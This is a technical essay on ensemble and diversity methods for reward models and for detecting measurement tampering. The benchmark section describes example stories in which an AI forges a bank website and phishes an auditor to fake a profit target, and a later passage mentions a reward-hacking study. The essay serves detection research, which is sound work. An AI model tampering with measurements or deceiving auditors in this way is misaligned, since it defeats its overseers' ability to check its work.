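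Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy templates and 76 hard ones for these actions. None of the easy templates can make a measurement falsely positive, and trusted programs use only these. The training set has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, and the rest have at least one negative measurement.

The second dataset consists of stories written by GPT-4 about an AI that has to earn a certain profit by a deadline. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, calling the bank and reading the transaction records. GPT-4 also labels whether the AI really reaches its target. In one fake positive, the AI forges the bank's website and sends the auditor a phishing email. Of the 3,825 training stories, 11% are trusted, 16% are real positives and 13% are fake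 positives.

### Fitting ACE and DivDis to the task

Daniels and colleagues applied both methods to these two datasets, with one head for the outcome and one for the measurements. The outcome and the measurements differ only on fake positives, so the mix rate is the share of fake positives, about 10%. The team therefore ran ACE with a bound of 0.1.

The heads need to disagree in only one direction. On a fake positive, the outcome head should output 0 and the measurement head 1. The reverse would be correct only if the diamond were still in the vault while some measurement was negative, which almost never happens in the data. ACE therefore keeps only the half of its loss that pushes head 1 towards 0 and head 2 towards 1. Head 1 then has to be the outcome detector, so labels are no longer needed to choose a head.

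DivDis fits the task less well. In the diamond training data, all the measurements are positive on 50% of untrusted programs, and the diamond is present on about 40%. Independent answers would differ on 50% of the programs (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4), five times the true mix rate.

Both losses can also require too much memory when training language models. ACE ranks the inputs in a batch and DivDis averages over them, so each needs the answers for the whole batch at once, but a large model may leave memory for only a few inputs at a time. Daniels and colleagues first computed all the answers without storing the information needed to update the weights. They then went through the batch in small groups, recomputed each group's answers with that information stored, and substituted them into the loss. This takes extra computation but should also work for larger models.

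They used CodeGen-350M, a code model with 350 million parameters, for the diamonds and Pythia-1B, with a billion, for the stories. They averaged the results over eight random seeds and compared ACE and DivDis with three other methods:

- **Training on trusted inputs:** A classifier learns to separate positive from negative trusted inputs, and the developer hopes that it generalises to the outcome.
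- **Predicting the measurements:** The score is the predicted probability that every measurement is positive.
- **Probing for evidence of tampering:** A small classifier on a frozen measurement-predicting model learns to separate trusted inputs from untrusted ones whose measurements conflict.

Probing relies on examples of failed tampering, in the hope that successful tampering looks similar inside the model. For example, if the vault seems to hold something as hard as a diamond but the word "Diamond" is missing, someone may have tried to fool the measurements and only partly succeeded.

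### Results

The benchmark's score is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen real positive scores higher than a randomly chosen fake one. If three real positives score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two fakes score 0.7 and 0.3, the real positive scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. A head that had learned the proxy perfectly would also get 0.5, because it would give every real and fake positive the same score.

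Probing for evidence of tampering did best, with an AUROC of 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of probing on the diamonds. On the stories, ACE did worse than probing but clearly better than the two simpler methods. DivDis also beat the simpler methods on both datasets but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories.

Beating the simpler methods on the stories is a low bar. In Roger and colleagues' original experiments, some of the simple methods failed there, and some ranked fake positives above real ones. The original scores for probing were also lower, at 0.95 on the diamonds and 0.86 on the stories. Daniels and colleagues suspect that differences in the starting model explain the gap, and they warn against comparing scores between the two papers. (The original story experiments also used a slightly larger model, Pythia-1.4B.)

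A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many of its targets at the threshold chosen for raising an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a monitor for language-model agents with an AUROC of 0.957 on one dataset. At a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught only 64% of its targets. Given 400 real positives and 100 fakes, a tampering detector with those rates would miss 36 fakes and wrongly flag about 20 real positives.

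### What the heads may have learned

The AUROC on the diamonds dataset doesn't prove that ACE's outcome head tracks the diamond. Roger and colleagues also tested a probe that learns only to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones. Its training doesn't label which untrusted inputs are fake, but it still distinguished real from fake positives well on this dataset, presumably because the fakes are stranger programs. ACE's outcome head learns to answer 1 on trusted positives and 0 on some untrusted inputs, so it could succeed in the same way. Detecting strangeness would be enough for this benchmark, but not for a system whose honest behavior is also strange.

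Daniels and colleagues also note that all the untrusted inputs, even those without tampering, are harder than the trusted ones. Two heads trained mainly on easy inputs may disagree about a hard one because neither can handle it, even if the outcome and the measurements agree. ACE could then select those inputs and increase the disagreement. Daniels and colleagues suggest combining ACE with methods that make a model's features for trusted and untrusted inputs more alike.

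The heads could also split on irrelevant features of the stories. GPT-4 wrote the trusted stories in very simple English, so one head could learn to answer 0 whenever the prose is elaborate, and training on the trusted labels would never penalise it. A head could also learn to answer 0 whenever a story involves crime. Roger and colleagues deliberately included untrusted stories in which the AI makes its money through hacking or forgery, which sounds like tampering, so this head would reject some real positives.

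ACE's loss doesn't use the separate measurements on untrusted inputs, whereas probing depends on conflicts between them. Daniels and colleagues therefore suggest that ACE might help against a system skilled enough never to leave traces of failed tampering. The benchmark's other two datasets would suit a test of this because they contain no strong evidence of failed tampering, but Daniels and colleagues tried neither. One is about edits to a text, and the other is about programs that pass their tests but are wrong. These datasets are also harder. On the programs, none of Roger and colleagues' techniques beat the simplest methods.

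ACE may also have benefited indirectly from the untrusted measurements. The benchmark starts from a model trained to predict the measurements on both parts of the data, and Daniels and colleagues trained such a model too. If ACE's heads started from it, their shared features already contained information about measurements that the ACE loss leaves out. Training ACE from the original pretrained model would show how much this matters.

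All of these datasets are fixed, and people or GPT-4 designed the tampering in advance. Roger and colleagues note that they did not train any system to evade the detectors, which would be a much harder test. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, doubts that developers can build robust, redundant measurements for most important tasks. That objection is more serious for probing than for ACE, which needs only a trusted set and one combined measurement.

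### Larger models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of DivDis, D-BAT or ACE on a language model much larger than Pythia-1B, so it is unknown whether the results hold for large models. A larger model might represent the outcome more clearly, which would help the heads separate it from the measurements, but it would also represent more irrelevant features that the heads could split on.

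*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) reports the nearest recent experiments. One loss it tests penalises a new ensemble member if its internal features group inputs in the same way as an earlier member's. On images, this loss raised accuracy on a new classification task to 35.7%, from 29.8% for members that differed only at random. In language modelling, Yunis found no version of the loss that beat a random ensemble on unfamiliar text. Neither a loss that rewarded different predictions nor two schemes that gave extra weight to certain words made a significant difference.

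These results are discouraging, but they don't establish whether ACE or DivDis would work on language models. Yunis's methods use no target data, so nothing directs the ensemble members towards inputs on which two particular rules conflict. The experiments also measured how well the ensemble predicted text, and an ensemble could learn two distinct rules without predicting text any better.

Suitable test cases for larger models already exist. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a language model trains on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer is always option A. Every training label is right, but the model learns to choose answers by position, and its behaviour also changes on kinds of data it wasn't trained on. The experiment doesn't appear to include a disagreement loss, but adding one would be simple. Shuffling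 four options at random would give target data with a known mix rate of 0.75, because the correct answer would not be in position A three times out of four.

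## Several prediction heads on one frozen model

When several heads share one frozen model, the developer can run each response through the model once and store the resulting vector, so a hundred heads need little more compute than one. But every head uses the same vectors, and simple algebra shows how much the heads can still disagree.

### What linear heads can disagree about

A linear head w gives a response the reward w · h(x, y). For each training pair, let d be the winner's feature vector minus the loser's. The head's reward gap on that pair, or margin, is w · d, and the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on this margin.

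Suppose two heads, w₁ and w₂, give the same margin on every training pair. Then

(w₁ − w₂) · dᵢ = 0 for every training pair i

The difference between the heads, v = w₁ − w₂, is therefore at right angles to every training difference, and also to every weighted sum of them. Those sums make up the *span* of the training differences. For a new pair, d splits into a part inside the span and a part at right angles to it, d⊥. The heads' margins on the new pair differ by

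v · d = v · d⊥

The heads must agree on the new pair if d⊥ is zero. Otherwise they can disagree by any amount, because adding c × d⊥ to a head changes its margin on that pair by c‖d⊥‖² without changing any training margin.

In a simple example, the model has only two features, where a tracks correctness and b tracks length. In every training pair, the preferred response exceeds the other by the same amount on both features, so the difference between their feature vectors is always a multiple of (1, 1). One head uses only a, with weights (1, 0), and the other uses only b, with weights (0, 1). The table gives each head's margins, followed in brackets by the probability that the first response wins.

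| Pair | Feature difference | Head reading a | Head reading b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | (1, 1) | 1 (0.73) | 1 (0.73) |
| New, more of both | (3, 3) | 3 (0.95) | 3 (0.95) |
| New, more correct but shorter | (1, −1) | 1 (0.73) | −1 (0.27) |
| New, more correct, same length | (2, 0) | 2 (0.88) | 0 (0.50) |

The heads differ by (1, −1), which is at right angles to (1, 1). They agree on (3, 3) because it lies in the span of the training pairs, even though no training pair had so large a lead. The last pair, (2, 0), is the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the heads score it differently only because of the (1, −1) part.

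A third property might be whether a source cited in the response exists. If the pretrained model computes nothing that depends on this property, two responses that differ only in it have identical feature vectors. Their difference is (0, 0), so every linear head gives a margin of zero. A nonlinear head also scores the two responses equally because it receives the same input for both, so training more heads would not help distinguish the real citation from the invented one.

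A linear head can also be unable to use a property that is present in the features. Suppose two features, a and b, are each 1 or −1, and the better responses are those where the two match. A linear head's rewards for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same total as its rewards for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so it can't score both matching responses above both mismatched ones, though a small nonlinear head can.

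How much freezing the model hurts performance depends on what the model learned to compute in earlier training. *RewardUQ* found that methods with a fixed shared model did worse than methods that adapt the model's layers when both started from a general-purpose Qwen 3 model. The fixed-model methods improved significantly when they started from a model already tuned on preference data.

### Near-ties in the training data

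Real preference data rarely leaves a direction in feature space completely unconstrained. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, has 2,048 features, and UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, has about 62,000 training pairs. With far more pairs than features, the feature differences within pairs probably span the whole space, so two heads with identical training margins would be identical everywhere. Heads can still differ in directions where the training pairs vary only a little, because this raises the loss only slightly.

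Suppose that 98% of the training pairs in the two-feature example have a difference of (1, 1), and 2% have (1, −1), with annotators split evenly on that 2%. The best head gives (1, −1) a margin of zero. Changing that margin to 0.63 or −0.63, while keeping the margin for (1, 1) fixed, raises the average loss by only about 0.001. One near-optimal head can therefore give the more correct response in a (1, −1) pair a 65% chance of being preferred, while another gives it 35%.

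For small changes, there is a general formula. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss at its minimum, the most that a head can change its margin on a new pair while raising the loss by at most ε is about

√( 2ε × dᵀ H⁻¹ d )

H is the average of p(1 − p) d dᵀ over the training pairs, where p is the predicted probability that the winner wins. Directions that the training pairs seldom cover have small values in H and large ones in its inverse. One method that *RewardUQ* compares estimates the uncertainty of a single linear head with nearly the same expression, but applies it to single responses and simplifies H. A developer can therefore often replace an ensemble of linear heads on frozen features with a formula.

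### Why different seeds give the same head

The Bradley-Terry loss of a linear head is convex in its weights, so different runs cannot end in separate local minima. The minimum is unique if the feature differences between paired responses span the whole space (full rank) and every head except w = 0 gets at least one training pair wrong (non-separable data). Large preference datasets usually meet the second condition, because annotators contradict themselves and each other. A penalty on the size of the weights also guarantees a single minimum, even if neither condition holds.

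A different seed changes where training starts and the order of the examples, but not the location of the minimum. Training long enough with a hundred seeds therefore produces a hundred copies of the same head, and any remaining differences between them mostly reflect how early the developer stopped training. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs could differ because they fine-tuned the whole network, and the loss for the whole network is not convex.

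Seeds do matter if the feature differences in the training pairs don't span the whole feature space and there is no penalty on the weights. The gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of those differences, so plain gradient descent never changes the part of a head outside their span. In the two-feature example, suppose the loss is lowest when the margin on (1, 1) is 1. A head that starts at (0.6, −0.2) ends at (0.9, 0.1) and relies mostly on correctness, while one that starts at (−0.5, 0.3) ends at (0.1, 0.9) and relies mostly on length. Even a weak penalty on the size of the weights removes this difference and brings both heads to about (0.5, 0.5), which gives (1, −1) a margin of zero.

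Another common way to vary the members is to train each on a different random sample of the data. This doesn't help with a perfect proxy. If the correct response is the longer one in every training pair, it is also the longer one in every sample of those pairs.

### Keeping the heads apart

One remedy is to change the penalty, so that it pulls each head towards its own random starting point instead of towards zero:

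loss for head k = (training loss) + λ‖w_k − w_k,start‖²

The training pairs then determine the head in the directions they cover well, and the starting point determines it in the others. In the example, the heads stay near (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used this penalty for small nonlinear heads on Gemini Nano, a Google model, and blocked the training signal from reaching the model. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) describes a similar design, with several such heads on a frozen model.

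A closely related remedy makes each member's output the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random network, called a *prior*. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proposed this for agents that learn by trial and error. Training fits the sum to the data, so the trainable network learns to cancel out the prior on the training inputs, but nothing forces it to do so on other inputs.

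For linear heads, the two remedies are the same. If a head's weights are u + w_start, where u is trainable and w_start is fixed, penalizing the size of u penalizes the distance between the head's weights and w_start. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove that in linear regression with Gaussian noise, either version produces exact samples from the Bayesian posterior if each member trains on targets with fresh noise added.

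The equivalence does not hold for deep networks. In one test by Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, an agent falls through a grid and earns a reward only if it moves right at every step, but each move right slightly reduces its total reward. If the agent explores at random, the number of attempts it needs roughly doubles with every extra row. Ensembles with added random functions worked on large grids, while the penalty on weights gave little or no benefit. The researchers suggest that because a deep network has so many weights, penalizing them may do little to control its output. Small heads on frozen features have far fewer weights, so the penalty may work better there.

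Both remedies produce disagreement without any target data, but it is undirected. If the starting weights are independent random numbers with standard deviation s, and the data fixes everything inside the span, the gap between two linear heads on a new pair has a standard deviation of

s × √2 × ‖d⊥‖

This measures how far the pair lies from the training data, whether the unfamiliar part concerns correctness, length or something trivial such as the number of semicolons. A head would rely on correctness and ignore every other open direction only by chance.

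Nonlinear heads can combine features, and their loss is no longer convex, so different seeds can lead to different functions. Different seeds don't guarantee useful variety, because all the heads may still learn the easiest rule. A diversity loss, such as the one in DivDis or ACE, is more directed because it acts on target inputs the designer chose. It can also be used with frozen features, although the published versions trained the shared network too.

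Dwaracherla and colleagues give some evidence that undirected variety is useful. Their system chose which responses a simulated person should compare. For each prompt, it generated 100 responses, drew two hypotheses at random, and submitted for comparison the response that each hypothesis scored highest. It reached a given response quality with far fewer comparisons than a system that picked pairs at random or the best system with a single reward estimate. Picking the pair for which the hypotheses' predictions differed most worked less well, perhaps because it uses comparisons on responses already known to be poor. The experiment measured the quality of the chosen responses, so it can't show whether any head had learned a recognisable concept.

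### Drawing hypotheses from an epinet

An *epinet* is a small network that turns one large model into an unlimited supply of hypotheses. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, define the output as

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ(φ(x), z)

Here μ(x) is the large network's ordinary output, φ(x) is its features, and z is a vector of random numbers. The epinet σ is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random one. Each value of z gives a different hypothesis, and drawing another requires only one more pass through the epinet. The epinet's training signal never reaches φ. The large network can still learn from its own output μ, or the developer can freeze it completely.

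Osband, Wen and colleagues evaluate an epinet by its joint predictions. A network might label a drawing "rabbit" or "duck" with 50% probability each, either because people are divided about the drawing or because the network has seen too few examples to determine which label is right. The two cases call for different predictions of the labels that two people would give. If people are divided, the labels are independent and match half the time, whereas if the network lacks data, the two labels should match, whichever they are. Underspecified training data is a case of the second kind, in which each hypothesis gives one label a high probability but different hypotheses favor different labels.

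On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a frozen image network with an added epinet made better joint predictions than 100 separately trained networks. The whole system had fewer parameters than two of those networks, and adding the epinet hardly changed the classification error. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports a similar advantage in joint predictions when the test images differ from the training images.

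In the ImageNet test, part of the fixed random function took the photograph itself as input, bypassing the frozen features. The hypotheses could therefore disagree about something the features left out, which heads on frozen features alone can't do. But that disagreement was random, and the trainable part couldn't learn to correct it because it received only the features. In a reward model, such disagreement might signal that a response is unusual, but it wouldn't produce a hypothesis that checks citations.

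### Training the shared model as well

Developers can also train the shared model along with the heads. Training can then add a property that the frozen features lacked, and the algebra above no longer limits the result. But training each head now changes the features that all of them use. In the two-feature example, the model might learn a single new feature, a + b, that predicts every training pair, and every head could then rely on it.

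In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tried an early version of this on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They added three linear heads, trained the model and heads together, and took the lowest of the three rewards as the final score. A larger reward model, standing in for human judgement, rated a policy trained against this score about as highly as one trained against three full reward models. The shared version also needed one pass through the preference data instead of three.

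Ahmed and colleagues relied on random starting points and the training process to make the heads differ. Stopping after one pass may have helped keep them different, since linear heads that share features tend to converge with more training. Taking the lowest of the heads' rewards is also a problem because, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out, each head can have a different zero point. Similar final results therefore don't show that the three heads had learned different rules.

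*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these remedies at a larger scale. It attaches an ensemble of nonlinear heads with fixed random priors to a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and also trains the model itself. With fewer than 20,000 simulated human choices, the algorithm matched ordinary training on 200,000. This gain came from the whole algorithm, which also updates the policy after each batch of choices. In the versions without an ensemble, replacing the single linear head with a nonlinear one brought no improvement, which suggests that any benefit from the heads came from having several of them.

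| Remedy | Does it leave the features frozen? |
|---|---|
| Penalty towards each head's own start | Yes, in Dwaracherla and colleagues' system and *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* |
| Fixed random priors | It can, but Asghari and colleagues also trained the shared model |
| Epinet | Its own training signal doesn't change them, and Osband, Wen and colleagues froze the whole image network |
| Nonlinear heads | They can, as in Dwaracherla and colleagues' system |
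| Diversity loss | It can, but DivDis and ACE trained the shared network |
| Training the shared model with the heads | No |

### HyRe: choosing among 100 heads

*Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024; revised and published in 2026) introduced hypothesis reweighting (HyRe), the most thorough test so far of many heads on one reward model. Yoonho Lee led both this work and DivDis. HyRe trains the heads once on general preference data, then uses a few labelled comparisons to weight them for each new purpose or user.

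In the main experiments, 100 heads add 550,000 parameters to a Gemma model with 2 billion, an increase of 0.03%. The heads can be this small because they share most of their parameters. The total is consistent with a single trainable network, with one hidden layer of 128 units and 100 outputs, plus a fixed random network of the same shape. In that design, the trainable part of each head is a linear function of the same 128 learned units. Lee, Williams and colleagues consider the fixed network crucial because without it the heads would adapt to one another and make similar predictions.

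The paper uses fixed random functions instead of diversity losses because, in early experiments, these losses often outweighed the training data and produced diverse but inaccurate heads. It gives no figures for this. It also describes its ensembles as "trained end-to-end", so it is unclear whether Gemma's own weights stayed frozen.

The weight of head k depends on L_k, the number of labelled comparisons it gets wrong:

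w_k = exp(−L_k) / Σ_j exp(−L_j)

Each mistake multiplies a head's weight by about 0.37 before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. The penalty is the same however confident the head was, which keeps a single odd comparison from dominating. Suppose three heads have judged five labelled comparisons and then disagree on a new pair.

| Head | Mistakes | exp(−mistakes) | Weight | Margin on the new pair |
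|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.26 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.050 | 0.04 | −2 |

With equal weights, the average margin is −1, so the ensemble ranks the second response higher. The new weights raise the average margin to about 0.12, which puts the first response slightly ahead. Updating the weights requires only the heads' predictions on the five labelled comparisons, with no further training.

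With 100 heads, the update is gentler. If one head makes no mistakes and the other 99 make two each, the perfect head gets only 7% of the weight. DivDis, by contrast, keeps one head and discards the rest. Lee, Williams and colleagues tried a version of HyRe that relied almost entirely on one head, and its accuracy was 92.9% with either one label or 20. The standard version improved from 92.7% with one label to 93.7% with 20, at which point its weights were spread over the equivalent of 43 heads.

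### Results on RewardBench

The RewardBench benchmark tests reward models on chat, safety and reasoning. Lee, Williams and colleagues added heads to three existing reward models and drew the labelled examples separately for each of the benchmark's datasets. "Oracle" weights are the best weights for the test data, so they show an upper limit that no developer could reach in practice.

| Starting reward model | Alone | Uniform weights | 5 examples | 10 examples | Oracle weights |
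|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 84.5% | 84.5% | 86.4% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 88.4% | 87.1% | 88.5% | 89.7% | 93.1% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 97.2% |

Simply averaging the heads never beat the starting model, and it made the second one worse. Using ten labeled examples per dataset improved on the starting model by 1.0 to 2.7 points. The paper reports 27 datasets, so this would take 270 labels in all.

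The paper also compares HyRe with models that led the field when the first version appeared, and those comparisons are now dated. HyRe's smallest ensemble, with ten examples, beat an August 2024 version of GPT-4 by half a point. By February 2026, *RewardUQ* was using a newer Skywork series trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Comparisons between rows of weights on the same starting model are still informative, because they don't depend on which other models were available.

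The gains were uneven. On GRM-Gemma-2B, ten examples raised accuracy on safety from 83.7% with uniform weights to 90.0%, and on reasoning from 89.8% to 92.3%. On the hardest chat comparisons, accuracy slipped from 72.9% to 72.5%, and the starting model alone had scored 75.2%. Oracle weights reached 81.8% there, so the heads could be combined into a better judge, but ten examples weren't enough to find the combination. (With 100 weights to choose and some small test sets, part of the oracle's lead is probably luck.)

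Choosing which comparisons to label made little difference. With five labels, random choice gave 87.0% and a method that looks for disagreement among the heads gave 87.1%. With 40 labels, they gave 88.8% and 89.0%. Labeling disputed examples had helped much more in the DivDis experiment on digits and vehicles, where two heads had each learned a separate concept and one label could show which head was right. HyRe's heads differ in many partly random ways, and each label does little to narrow the choice among them.

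The individual heads differed widely in accuracy. When Lee, Williams and colleagues compared the best and worst heads on each of 21 RewardBench datasets, the average gap was 73 percentage points. On a set of offensive requests that a model should refuse, one head got every comparison right and another got every one wrong. The second head might have learned that helping is always better than refusing, which would be a real alternative hypothesis. But a head can also score badly because its random component still dominates on unfamiliar text. Checking each head's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs would help distinguish these explanations, since a hypothesis in the sense used here has to fit the original data.

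### Helpful and harmless responses

A clearer test of whether the heads contain two opposing concepts uses two datasets from Anthropic. People compared responses for helpfulness in one dataset and for harmlessness in the other. The two goals often conflict, because the most harmless response to a dangerous request may be a refusal.

| Reward model | Accuracy on helpfulness | Accuracy on harmlessness |
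|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68.0% | 52.2% |
| Heads with uniform weights | 66.3% | 50.9% |
| Heads reweighted for helpfulness | 68.4% | 51.2% |
| Heads reweighted for harmlessness | 64.2% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned on helpfulness | 73.0% | 32.6% |
| Fine-tuned on harmlessness | 32.1% | 73.3% |

(The first version of the paper seems to have the labels of the two reweighted rows the wrong way round.)

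The two fine-tuned models behave as distinct hypotheses would, each scoring about 73% on its own goal and well below chance on the other. Reweighting the ensemble for harmlessness raised its harmlessness score by 6.8 points over uniform weights, about 30% of the gap to the model fine-tuned on harmlessness, and lowered its helpfulness score by 2.1 points. Reweighting for helpfulness brought the ensemble back to roughly the starting model's scores.

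Fine-tuning had a full training set for each goal, so HyRe was very unlikely to match it. HyRe is also limited to weighted averages of heads it has already trained. If no weighted average of the 100 heads is close to the harmlessness rule, more labels won't help. An oracle row for these two datasets would show whether the heads or the labels limited HyRe's performance.

### Datasets where reweighting did nothing

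WILDS is a collection of datasets whose test examples come from different places, times or groups of people than the training examples. Lee, Williams and colleagues tested HyRe on five of them. It helped on Camelyon17, where the model must predict whether a tissue image from a hospital outside the training data contains a tumour. Accuracy rose from 71.5% with uniform weights to 75.2%, although results varied by several points between runs. With four or eight labelled images, reweighting beat fine-tuning on the same images, but with more labels fine-tuning was more accurate.

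Reweighting made no difference on the other four datasets. Each dataset has its own performance measure, where higher is better.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Heads, uniform weights | Heads, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 56.0 | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 53.8 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 31.3 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | 30.8 | 30.9 | 31.0 |

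Averaging several heads did slightly better than ordinary training. Lee, Williams and colleagues suggest that some of these shifts don't expose any ambiguity in the training data, in which case the heads that work on the old examples also work on the new ones. The scores would look the same if the training data were ambiguous but no head had learned the rule that the new examples require. On CivilComments, where the score is accuracy on the group of comments the model classifies least accurately, the best specialised method in the paper's comparison reached 75.3. So a better rule could be learned, at least by a method that also used the group label of each training comment.

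## Low-rank adapters as separate hypotheses

Heads on a frozen model can't use anything missing from its features. Low-rank adapters let each ensemble member have its own features without a separate copy of the model. But each adapter makes only a small change to the same weights, so the members may all still learn the same rule.

### The adapter equation

A layer of a language model multiplies its input vector z by a weight matrix W. An adapter freezes W and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices:

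output = W z + B A z

If W is a d × d matrix, then A is r × d and B is d × r, where r is the adapter's rank. Some versions, such as the one in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023), also multiply BA by a fixed scaling factor.

Each attention matrix in Meta's Llama 2 7B is 4,096 × 4,096, or 16,777,216 weights. A rank-8 adapter for one of these matrices has 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many. Five adapters, one for each hypothesis, would add about 2% to the matrix's weight count.

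Developers usually fill A with random numbers and B with zeros. BA is then zero, so all members start as the same function, except for any heads they don't share.

The first training step moves the members in similar directions. Suppose plain gradient descent with learning rate η trains on one input z, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. While B is zero, A has no gradient, and B becomes −η g (Az)ᵀ. The layer's output on another input z′ then changes by

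−η g × (Az · Az′)

Training W itself would have changed the output on z′ by −η g × (z · z′). A random A roughly preserves the angles between inputs, up to a constant factor, so each member starts as a noisy copy of full fine-tuning. If z and z′ have equal length and are at right angles, full fine-tuning leaves the output on z′ unchanged. An adapter changes it by a random amount, typically 1/√r of the change on z, or about 35% at rank 8 and 9% at rank 128.

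### What adapters can do that heads can't

Suppose the input to a middle layer contains two values, a for correctness and c for whether a cited source exists. The weight matrix W keeps a but drops c, giving (a, 0), so no head further up can recover c. A rank-one adapter with A = (0, 1) and B = (0, 1)ᵀ adds (0, c), and the output becomes (a, c). Adapters in earlier layers can also help build combinations of features that a linear head couldn't compute. But training them on preference data probably won't add information that the pretrained model lacks, such as whether an unfamiliar source exists.

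Several things keep each member close to the shared model. A rank-8 adapter responds to only eight combinations of a layer's 4,096 input values, so an input orthogonal to all eight produces the same output as it would without the adapter. Each adapter starts training with no effect on the model, and weight decay, if the developer uses it, pulls the adapter back towards that state. The members also usually fit the same preference data.

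Adapters cost more than heads when scoring responses, because members with adapters throughout the network each need their own pass through it.

### The diversity term in UP-RLHF

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models with five adapters each. They found that disagreement between the adapters in ordinary ensembles was a poor measure of uncertainty. They suspected that the adapters were too alike, but did not report comparing their predictions directly.

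Their method, UP-RLHF, adds a term that pushes the members' A matrices apart. It stacks the A matrices of all N members into one tall matrix with Nr rows, then computes

diversity = (nuclear norm) / (Frobenius norm)

The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs along each of its independent directions. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Zhai and colleagues wanted to maximise the number of independent rows, but that number is hard to optimise directly, so they used the nuclear norm as a substitute. Dividing by the Frobenius norm prevents larger weights alone from raising the score.

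Take two members of rank one, each with a single row of length 1:

| Rows | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Frobenius norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical: (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1.41 and 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 60 degrees apart | 1.22 and 0.71 | 1.93 | 1.41 | 1.37 |
| At right angles: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.41 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The printed training objective, slightly simplified, is

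L = Σ ln σ( r̄(winner) − r̄(loser) ) + λ × (average diversity ratio)

Here r̄ is the average of the members' rewards, and the diversity ratio is presumably averaged over the adapted weight matrices. The signs in L match the paper's stated aim only if training maximises L, although the paper calls it a loss. Minimising L would teach the model to prefer losing responses and make the A matrices more alike. A developer who minimises the usual loss, which has a minus sign before the logarithm, must therefore also subtract the diversity term.

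The objective also requires only the average reward to fit the data. Two members that score the winner above the loser by 3 and −1 have the same loss as two members that both score it higher by 1, although the member with the negative margin ranks the pair incorrectly. A member of this ensemble therefore may not be a hypothesis in the sense used here, and the developer would have to check each member's accuracy separately.

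### Different matrices can give the same predictions

The diversity ratio depends only on A, whereas a member's predictions depend on the product BA and on the inputs. At the start of training, the A matrices of five rank-8 members have 40 random rows in total, each with 4,096 entries. These rows are almost orthogonal, so the diversity ratio is already about 99.9% of its maximum, √40 or 6.32. But B is still zero, so the adapters don't affect any prediction. The diversity term can barely increase a ratio that starts this high, so its main effect must be to stop training from pulling the A matrices together later.

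B can also cancel a difference in A after training has begun. As Doyle, Hu and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking*, any invertible change to the factors can leave their product unchanged:

(B M⁻¹)(M A) = B A

Suppose two identical rank-two members have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), which gives a ratio of 1.09. Changing one member's rows to (0.1, 0) and (0, 1) raises the ratio to 1.41. Multiplying the columns of that member's B by 10 and 0.1 compensates for this change, so its predictions stay the same.

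Two members with different BA can still give the same outputs on some inputs. For example, if two rank-one members share the same B but one has A = (1, 0) and the other has A = (0, 1), their outputs match whenever the two input values are equal. This would be ideal if those values tracked correctness and length, because the members would agree on the training data, where the two agree, and differ where they conflict. But the diversity term doesn't depend on what the values represent, so it would be just as high if the rows responded to punctuation and spelling.

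The ratio can also miss real differences. Two members with the same A but opposite signs in B change the layer's output in opposite directions, yet their A matrices count as identical. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) avoids part of this problem by treating the combined matrix, W plus the product of A and B, as the ensemble member and A and B as auxiliary. Comparing predictions is more direct, though, because different combined matrices can give the same answers.

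### Reward-model results

Zhai and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with ordinary and diverse adapter ensembles. They used OPT-350M, a small Meta model, to judge summaries of Reddit posts, and Llama 2 7B to judge how helpful a digital assistant's replies were. Calibration error is meant to measure the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, so lower is better.

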